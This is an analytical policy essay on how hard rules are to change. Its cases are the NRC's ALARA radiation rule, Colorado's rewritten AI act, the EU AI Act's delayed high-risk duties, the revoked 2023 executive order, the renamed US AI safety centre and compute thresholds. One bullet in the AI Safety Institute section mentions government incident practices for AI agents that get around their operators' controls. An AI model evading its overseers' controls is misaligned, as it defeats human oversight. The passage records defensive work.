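A rule that is hard to change may not have done much damage. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of American data to model the cost of a plant from its parts and estimate which changes, such as those in materials or labour productivity, made each part more expensive.

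They traced over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the standardised reactor hardware, such as labour supervision. Containment buildings, the heavy structures that enclose reactors, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Plants built to an existing design also cost more than the first of their kind, whereas most industries would expect later versions to be cheaper.

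These results are evidence against blaming regulation for everything. But part of the soft costs may be regulatory too, because supervisors spend some of their time on inspections, paperwork and redesigns that regulators require. The study also doesn't separate the effects of radiation rules from those of requirements about earthquakes, fires or backup cooling, which would exist even if low doses of radiation were harmless.

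The NRC estimates that removing ALARA, together with several related changes, would save the industry about $9.53 million a year and save state regulators and the NRC itself roughly another $0.95 million. The industry savings would be spread across hospitals and industrial users of radioactive materials as well as power companies, and they are small compared with the billions of dollars that a single large reactor costs.

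The agency cautions that it could not quantify every benefit. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks that companies designing smaller ones could move faster. The low estimate could mean that ALARA never cost very much, or that it cost a great deal through designs and habits that operators will now keep. A critic of the rule needs the second explanation to be true, but that would mean repeal comes too late to recover most of the money.

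### The dispute over low doses

Most of the official scientific bodies support LNT as a basis for protection. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists the National Academy of Sciences, the ICRP, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the National Cancer Institute among them. In 2018, the congressionally chartered National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed recent studies of exposed populations and recommended that regulators keep using the model. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

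The critics include researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre. *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), published by Reason, summarises their July 2025 report. They found that studies have generally shown no statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly, and they point to the ways cells repair damaged DNA. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection specialists, likewise regards effects below about 10 rem as statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Idaho researchers would still keep the current annual limit of 5 rem for workers, and would set the limit for the public at 0.5 rem.

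Their strongest evidence is also ambiguous. With the k used above, 10 rem adds half a percentage point to a 20 percent risk, and a study with fewer than about 50,000 people in each group would miss that increase more than half the time, even if LNT were exactly right. The same limit prevents defenders of the model from observing the straight line continuing down to zero. They argue from biology that the body's defences against tumours are efficient but imperfect, and that there is no reason to expect them to work differently against tumours caused by radiation.

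Someone can accept LNT and still think ALARA went too far, because reducing a very small risk may not be worth a large expense, particularly if that expense keeps people burning coal. Someone who doubts LNT may still want to keep ALARA as a precaution. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the principle "a fair idea" in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), but said that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that dropping it would remove the incentive to maintain practices that have protected workers and the public. They disagree about what companies do when they aren't required to go below a limit, and no study of cancer rates can settle that.

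### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, was meant to modernise licensing and encourage new kinds of reactor. Among other things, it amended the NRC's performance and reporting requirements, but it did not change the radiation standards.

President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within eighteen months, reconsider LNT and ALARA, and consider setting fixed limits below which it would treat radiation as acceptable without further precautions.

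The president had told the NRC to rethink the science. In July 2026, the agency proposed to keep the linear model and the existing dose limits but remove ALARA, the rule built on that model. It kept the model because it had found no alternative with scientific consensus and no evidence to support a threshold for cancer. In place of ALARA, operators would have to take specified precautions as doses rose through set levels below the limit. Workers could exceed the annual limit under certain conditions if their doses over several years stayed within bounds, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case.

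Reactions did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Former Environmental Protection Agency staff called the changes deeply flawed and wanted the NRC to redo or abandon them (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, welcomed the decision to keep LNT but had concerns about other parts of the proposal.

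ALARA was still in the NRC's regulations in the autumn of 2026, although the Energy Department had already stopped using it. In February 2026 the NRC scheduled the final rule for November 23, the last day of the eighteen months. By September the expected date was February 17, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

Other parts of the overhaul moved faster:

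- In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors on which it had been working before the order.
- In October it allowed companies applying for commercial licences to reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects.
- In November it published stricter deadlines for contested licensing hearings. After receiving comments it had dropped a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports.
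- Also in November it narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. That change takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first.

The NRC could shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) but not abolish it, because Congress created the committee by statute in 1957, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC's power over mandatory hearings is limited in the same way. By May 2026 it had made them more flexible, but only Congress can end the duty to hold them when nobody asks for one. Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill to do that in November. Some nuclear rules are therefore harder to reverse than others, because changing them takes both chambers of Congress and the president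 rather than a vote of the five commissioners.

If the radiation rule comes out on its new date, the NRC will have taken twenty-one months from the order to remove a principle that had lasted half a century. Its staff had failed to update the same regulations in fourteen years. The difference was that a president wanted the change, partly because AI data centres need electricity. This fits Freitas-Groff's explanation of why laws last. The rule was hard to change while nobody with enough power was paying attention to it.

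Undoing the reform could prove harder than making it. A later commission could write ALARA back into the regulations through a rulemaking, but replacing the experience of veteran inspectors would take decades, and the NRC has been losing staff at an unusual rate. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people were the ones leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them, as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

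### How a finding takes on the lifespan of a rule

LNT is a weaker example of outdated science in law than its critics think, because official scientific bodies have kept the model at least as long as the law has. Scientists have been free to replace it since the 1950s but have not, mainly because the studies needed to settle the question would be impossibly large.

The method for calculating doses is a clearer case. The ICRP could improve its method by publishing a new document, and did so around 1990 and again in 2007. The NRC took fourteen years to adopt the 1977 version and, nineteen years after the 2007 version appeared, still does not require it. This is a problem even if the old calculations are not dangerous. Once the NRC had written them into binding rules, correcting them also required a rulemaking and new procedures at every licensed site.

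If a legislature copies a paper's mistake into a statute, everyone has to act on it for as long as the statute is in force. In the worked example, the mistaken paper does 5 units of total harm. With the bad law's yearly harm and rates of correction and fading, the paper's total rises to 121 units, almost as much as the law's.

AI researchers may be in a similar position when lawmakers borrow a measurement or a compute threshold from their work. If it turns out to be wrong, researchers can publish a correction but cannot change the statute that relied on it. The error then belongs partly to research and partly to policy, so counting it only as a policy mistake understates the risk from research.

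Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on the science of the time. The same NRC proposal would let operators use newer methods of calculating doses without applying for an exemption, so they could adopt the next improvement before the next major revision. Calculations would be less uniform, because two sites could calculate the same exposure differently, and the regulator would have to judge whether each method is sound.

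## Colorado and the European Union: two AI laws rewritten before they fully applied

Two recent AI laws changed much faster than the American radiation rules did. Colorado and the European Union (EU) each adopted a broad AI law in the spring of 2024 and rewrote it within about two years, before its main duties applied. These two cases are evidence against the view that AI laws stay as they were passed. But neither government went back to the law it had before 2024, so an opponent of AI regulation could reasonably say that nothing was undone.

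### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's legislature passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in four weeks. The bill entered the Senate on April 10, 2024. On May 8, the House approved it 41 to 22, and the Senate accepted the House's changes and passed it again 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

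As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan or other financial service, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or an essential government service. Software that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, unlike a spam filter.

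Legislators wanted to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Developers, who build or substantially modify the systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from it. If a company completed a list of specified tasks, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise.

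Deployers had the heavier list. They had to:

- run a risk-management programme and keep it up to date;
- complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification, covering its purpose, its data, any known risk of discrimination and how they monitored it;
- tell people before a high-risk system helped to decide something about them;
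- after an unfavourable decision, give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Developers had to give deployers the documents needed for these assessments and publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act.

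Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but in a letter to the legislature he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He objected that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Most laws are not signed by someone who wants them amended, so Colorado's act was probably easier to change than a typical one.

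### Two years of attempts to change it

The duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026, which gave legislators more than a year and a half to agree on changes. They still had not agreed when they met in a special session in August 2025. The original version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have replaced the 2024 provisions with transparency rules. By the end of the session, legislators had reduced the bill to a delay of the start date to June 30, 2026.

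Polis then convened a working group in the autumn of 2025, and in 2026 the legislature adopted the group's framework largely intact, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The new bill, SB 26-189, passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, almost two years after he signed the original and less than seven weeks before it would have applied.

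Pressure also came from outside the state. President Trump had issued Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general to stop him from enforcing the 2024 act. On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, the court temporarily barred enforcement after xAI and the attorney general jointly asked it to. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes these events.

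Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine list the lawsuit and extensive industry lobbying among the reasons for the rewrite. The lawsuit can't be the main reason, because the governor had asked for changes two years before xAI sued, and his working group had met the previous autumn. The lawsuit and the June deadline may explain why legislators agreed in 2026 after failing to in 2025.

Supporters of the first law helped to replace it, including Senator Robert Rodriguez, a lead sponsor of both acts. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors presented the replacement bill as a balance between consumers and business, and said that someone denied a job or housing by automated technology deserves to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. Opponents of the first law could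 therefore get it changed without defeating its original supporters, but they had to settle for a law those supporters could accept.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals Part 17 of the state's consumer protection law, which contained the 2024 act, and replaces it with new text under the same number. The new act refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI, so it can also cover simpler software that scores or ranks people.

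| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the act | It is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | It materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme and annual impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
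| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Protection for companies that correct their mistakes | A legal defence if they also follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general alone | The attorney general alone |

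The 2026 act is mostly less demanding than the 2024 act, but it requires more of several kinds of business. The 2024 act treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their own regulators examined their use of AI systems under suitable rules. The new act removes that exemption, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that small businesses also lost an exemption and that the maximum fine is $20,000 per violation. People from other states gained rights when a Colorado business assesses them for an opportunity in Colorado. Legal services, however, are no longer on the list of consequential decisions.

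Lawyers disagree about whether the new test covers more systems or fewer. Goodwin's lawyers think it may cover more, because an output now has to be only a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor, while the old act required a "substantial" one. The National Law Review's May 2026 analysis calls the new standard higher. The second reading fits the texts better. The 2024 act defined a substantial factor as one that assists in a decision and is capable of altering the outcome, which is a low bar despite the name. The 2026 act requires the output to actually affect the outcome. Much still depends on how the attorney general applies the test. His October draft rules presumed that certain outputs materially influence a decision unless the company shows otherwise.

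Companies may keep doing some of what the deleted duties required. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under older anti-discrimination laws, divides liability between them according to fault, and voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. Goodwin's lawyers expect companies to keep testing their systems so that they can show a court they were careful. But law firms have an interest in telling clients that there is still work to do, and Goodwin's lawyers made this prediction before any company had operated under the new act.

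### The start date and the court order

At the end of November 2026, the new act was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave that date in August, and it had not changed when the department adopted the final rules on November 19, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

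Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules came out. The department had instead promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise would not bind the attorney general later.

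Enforcement will start after the act takes effect. The April court order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same session. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the new act, and the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not file a request.

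The order protects companies according to when a violation happens, so Colorado's act may be unenforceable for violations in its first months. If an employer rejects an applicant in January 2027 without the required notice and the court rules in April, the attorney general could not pursue the employer for that rejection even in May. The applicant could not sue under the act either, because it creates no private right to sue, but could still bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

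### Three ways to change the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. This high-risk category overlaps heavily with Colorado's, whose legislators had partly modelled their act on the European one. The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whatever people use them for.

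The duties were to begin in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were to follow on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, on August 2, 2027.

Changing the main text of the AI Act takes an amending regulation. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have to approve it. This resembles the American requirement for approval by two chambers and a president, except that the legislators cannot introduce the bill themselves. If a majority of the Parliament wanted to repeal the Act, it could only ask the Commission to propose a repeal.

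Some numbers and lists in the Act are easier to change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. American law uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the EU threshold on its own by a delegated act. Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

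If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption, and its provider could stop the additional risk assessments and incident reports that the Act requires for models with systemic risk. A wrong threshold also does less damage than it would in a more rigid law, because a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Officials can therefore respond without a new statute if researchers find that training compute has become a poor guide to danger.

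The Commission can also use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, but the Act makes it harder to remove a use than to add one. The statute therefore contains something like Clark's ratchet, which is normally a claim about politics. To add a use within the areas already on the list, the Commission must find that it is at least as risky as the existing ones. To remove one, it must find both that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

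Technical standards can be changed without amending the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve, for instance, an appropriate level of accuracy, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work out what that means in tests and documents. Companies do not have to follow the standards. Once the Commission has officially published the references to the standards, though, authorities presume that companies following them meet the corresponding duties. The standards bodies can later revise a bad test without changing the duty.

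The arrangement also makes the law depend on committees that lawmakers do not control. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. In late 2025, companies still had no agreed way to show that they met the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply in August 2026.

### The Omnibus

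On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin after the Commission confirmed that standards and other help were available, or on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and made those the fixed dates. They reached a political agreement in May 2026, the same month Polis signed Colorado's replacement law.

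The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2, 2026.

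Legislators kept the AI Act's basic design, which sorts uses by risk, but postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, and the training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk remained at 10^25 floating-point operations. Opponents of the high-risk rules gained a sixteen-month delay but no commitment that the rules would change afterward.

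The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which is quick for the EU. Because the standards were late, companies had no agreed way to meet their duties. Even people who wanted strict rules could see that problem, so supporters and opponents of the Act had a shared reason to act. A proposal to weaken the rules permanently would not have given them that shared reason and would probably have taken longer.

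### Repeal and return to the earlier state

Colorado could have returned its law to what it was in 2023 with one sentence deleting part 17. Instead, the legislature passed a 24-page bill that replaced the part. Whether this counts as undoing the 2024 act depends on which earlier version of the law someone wanted to restore.

A company that objected only to annual impact assessments got what it wanted. In Schubert and Garfinkel's terms, the direct cost of return was one bill, plus the lobbying and two years of argument behind it. For the new act, the state budgeted only $46,190 for the Department of Law in the first year, enough for two fifths of a full-time post. The rewrite gave almost nothing to a company that objected to any state regulation of automated hiring. For that company, Colorado is no closer to the law of 2023 than it was in 2024, and may be farther from it, since two large majorities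 have now voted for rules of this kind.

Colorado's policy on automated decisions would also count as having survived under Freitas-Groff's method but as a major change under Berry's, and a list of repealed AI laws would include it as a repeal. Someone who cites Colorado as proof that AI laws are easy to undo, or that they never go away, has usually chosen one of these ways of counting without saying so.

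Both cases fit Clark's claim that governments keep the powers they receive. Colorado's attorney general kept the exclusive power to enforce the law, and the new act requires him to write rules where the old one only allowed him to. The European Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models, and the EU banned more uses of AI than before. The two governments mainly gave up or postponed paperwork and preventive duties for companies. Clark's ratchet may therefore describe public authority fairly well, but it may be a rather poor description of the individual rules made under it. Two cases cannot settle this, especially as both governments still had majorities that favoured regulating AI.

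### Changing a law before it applies

Laws may be easiest to change between adoption and the day they begin to apply, because few companies have reorganised their work around the rules and nobody has benefited from them yet. In Colorado, no job applicant had used the 2024 act to overturn a rejection, so no group stood to lose something it already had. Nuclear operators, by contrast, already had a legal defence that depended on the existing dose limits.

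According to Freitas-Groff, most laws lose people's attention, but a start date also renews it. People who advise clients keep following duties that will soon begin. Each postponement sets a new date, which creates another occasion for lobbying. Colorado's act went through this twice, and the EU's high-risk duties will go through it again before December 2027.

The EU's AI law allows a rough comparison between rules that had taken effect and rules that had not. In the Omnibus, legislators postponed high-risk duties that had not begun but left alone the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied. But the two sets of duties differed in other ways. The general-purpose rules fall on a small number of large companies, which could sign a code of practice that had been ready since July 2025, whereas thousands of firms were still waiting for the high-risk standards. Rules already in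 effect were also open to challenge, since the Commission proposed softening a duty, applied since February 2025, for companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use.

Changing a law this early has a serious weakness because nobody knows yet how the law works. No one had seen whether Colorado's impact assessments caught discrimination, or measured what they cost or whether companies were leaving the state because of them. Legislators changed the act because of forecasts, lobbying and a lawsuit, and they may have removed its best provisions along with its worst. EU lawmakers had at least learned that the standards were late, but it's hard to name a fact about the Colorado act's effects that was known in 2026 and unknown in 2024.

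In the worked example, a legislature that repealed the bad law before it applied would avoid 120 of its 125 units of harm. The other 5 would be mostly money spent on preparation. The period before a law applies is therefore when a legislature can correct a mistake with the least harm. It is also when a legislature can most easily make one, because a beneficial law repealed at that stage loses nearly all of its benefit.

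### Money spent and protection lost

Companies had begun spending money to prepare for Colorado's 2024 act, and they can't recover it. How much they spent is unknown. The act offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework, and Jones Walker's lawyers say this defence shaped many compliance budgets. Although the defence has since been removed, they advise clients to keep their compliance programmes as sound governance. An inventory of a company's automated systems is useful under either act, but a template for annual impact assessments may now be useful only if another law requires those assessments.

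The state has no total either. Crenshaw complained that it had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost businesses. He represents the companies that would pay, but the lack of an analysis equally weakens claims that the cost is small.

The firms that prepared early for the 2024 act probably lost the most, and those that waited saved money. Other companies may therefore delay preparing for the next AI law. That would make future laws cheaper to reverse, because companies would have spent less preparing for them. But companies would also be less ready when a law took effect, which would give them another argument for postponing it.

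People who wanted the original rules see the changes as lost protection. In November 2025 more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider omnibus package, which also covers data protection law, the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In Colorado, consumer advocates at the October 2026 hearing warned the attorney general against weakening the new act's rules, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). By then the duties of the 2024 act were no longer under consideration, so the advocates were defending its replacement.

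Their case is strongest on the annual impact assessments. Under the 2026 act, people can ask for an explanation after an unfavourable decision, correct wrong data and have a person review the decision. But a rejected applicant cannot tell from a single rejection that the software turns down people over 50 twice as often as equally qualified younger people. A company could find this pattern by examining thousands of decisions, and the 2024 act would have required it to look for such risks every year. Goodwin predicts that fear of lawsuits will lead companies to do this anyway. That may prove right for large employers with legal departments, but it seems less likely for a small landlord using bought-in screening software.

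The European delay will also have effects after it ends. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. Moving the date by sixteen months therefore exempts systems that companies bring to market during the delay. If a provider sells hiring software in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, employers could still be using it in the 2030s without the safeguards the original timetable would have required. Legislators could end the exemption with another amendment, but that would not reverse the software's earlier rejections of job applicants.

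## The 2023 executive order and Anthropic's pause pledge: rules made without a statute

Colorado and the EU needed votes in elected chambers to change their AI laws, but a president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a company's board can rewrite its own safety policy. In Schubert and Garfinkel's terms, the direct cost of return for such rules is close to zero, so they look like the safest way to govern a technology that people don't yet understand. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and a pledge that Anthropic had made six weeks earlier are good tests of that idea, because the people in charge later cancelled the order and replaced the pledge.

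### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 required companies training a sufficiently powerful model, or planning to, to report to the government. They had to describe the training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous. Biden did not need a new vote in Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

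The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This ended the reporting duty at once. Public estimates suggest that no company had yet released a model above 10^26 operations, so the duty had hardly begun to matter. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished it. If the department had finished the regulation, the new administration would probably have needed another rulemaking, with a reasoned explanation, to remove the duty.

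Three days after the revocation, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including policies and regulations (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Although Trump had already revoked the order itself, officials still had to find and assess more than a year of work done under it.

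### The AI Safety Institute after the order

The Commerce Department had announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order. The institute was to test advanced models and write guidance on their safety. Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The order had not created the institute, so revoking the order did not close it.

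On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

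By the autumn of 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Much of the work would have been familiar to the original staff:

- With the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, the centre wrote ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
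- The company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Its partnership with the centre dates from February 2025, after the revocation but before the first renaming, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

The centre was still in poor shape. It had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees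 might alter or mute the findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026).

Revoking the order therefore fully satisfied companies that objected to compulsory reports, but it did much less for people who opposed government testing of AI models, because the centre kept its staff, host agency and subject. The centre may even become harder to remove. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In Lewis's data, agencies established by statute lasted longer.

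Although the centre survived, people who had supported the institute mainly because it would publish independent test results had lost much of what they valued by late 2026, without any vote to abolish the institute. An agency that is hard to close can still be easy to weaken, so a count of surviving agencies would miss this kind of reversal.

### How 10^26 reached state law

Biden's order did not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Public estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Officials probably wanted a line just above the existing models, so that the duty would apply only to the next generation.

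The threshold of 10^26 operations also did not cover small companies, since few start-ups or universities could reach it by accident. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A company with 30,000 such chips would need just over three months.

The order's reporting thresholds were provisional. They applied only until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order also told the Secretary to update regularly. Nobody knew how quickly training methods would improve, so it made sense to let a department revise the thresholds. Commerce still had not replaced them when the order was revoked in January 2025.

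State legislators had begun borrowing the number by then. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53, which he signed a year later, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", nearly the same wording as Biden's order. The law counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

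New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also required a training cost above $100 million, but amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's.

Legislators had practical reasons to copy the number. Companies and their lawyers already knew it, a state without its own AI laboratory had no obvious way to derive a better one, and different numbers in different states would have made compliance harder. Putting the number in a statute also changed who can correct it. Under Biden's order, a Cabinet secretary could have corrected it. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them, which makes California's number harder to correct than the EU's. Revoking an executive order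 does not change the state statutes that copied from it.

### Training compute as a first filter

A fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that matter as training becomes more efficient. If developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, an eighth of the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability for far less compute. Models now also improve a lot when they use more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. A specialised biological model could be dangerous well below 10^26, and California did not copy the lower threshold that Biden's order set for such models.

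People who defend the threshold accept most of this, but they see it only as a way to identify the handful of developers a regulator should ask for information. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, and an outsider can roughly check the figure against the company's chips and electricity. Defining dangerous models by what they can do would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but capabilities are far harder to measure.

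Anthropic has tried that alternative. When it announced a new safety policy, it reported that the capability levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

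Anthropic's experience with compute was mixed. Compute helped it decide when to test its models. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that from October 2024 the company would test them comprehensively after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. The company had also tried to keep a sixfold margin in effective compute between its tests and the danger level, but gave this up because its methods could not support confident predictions.

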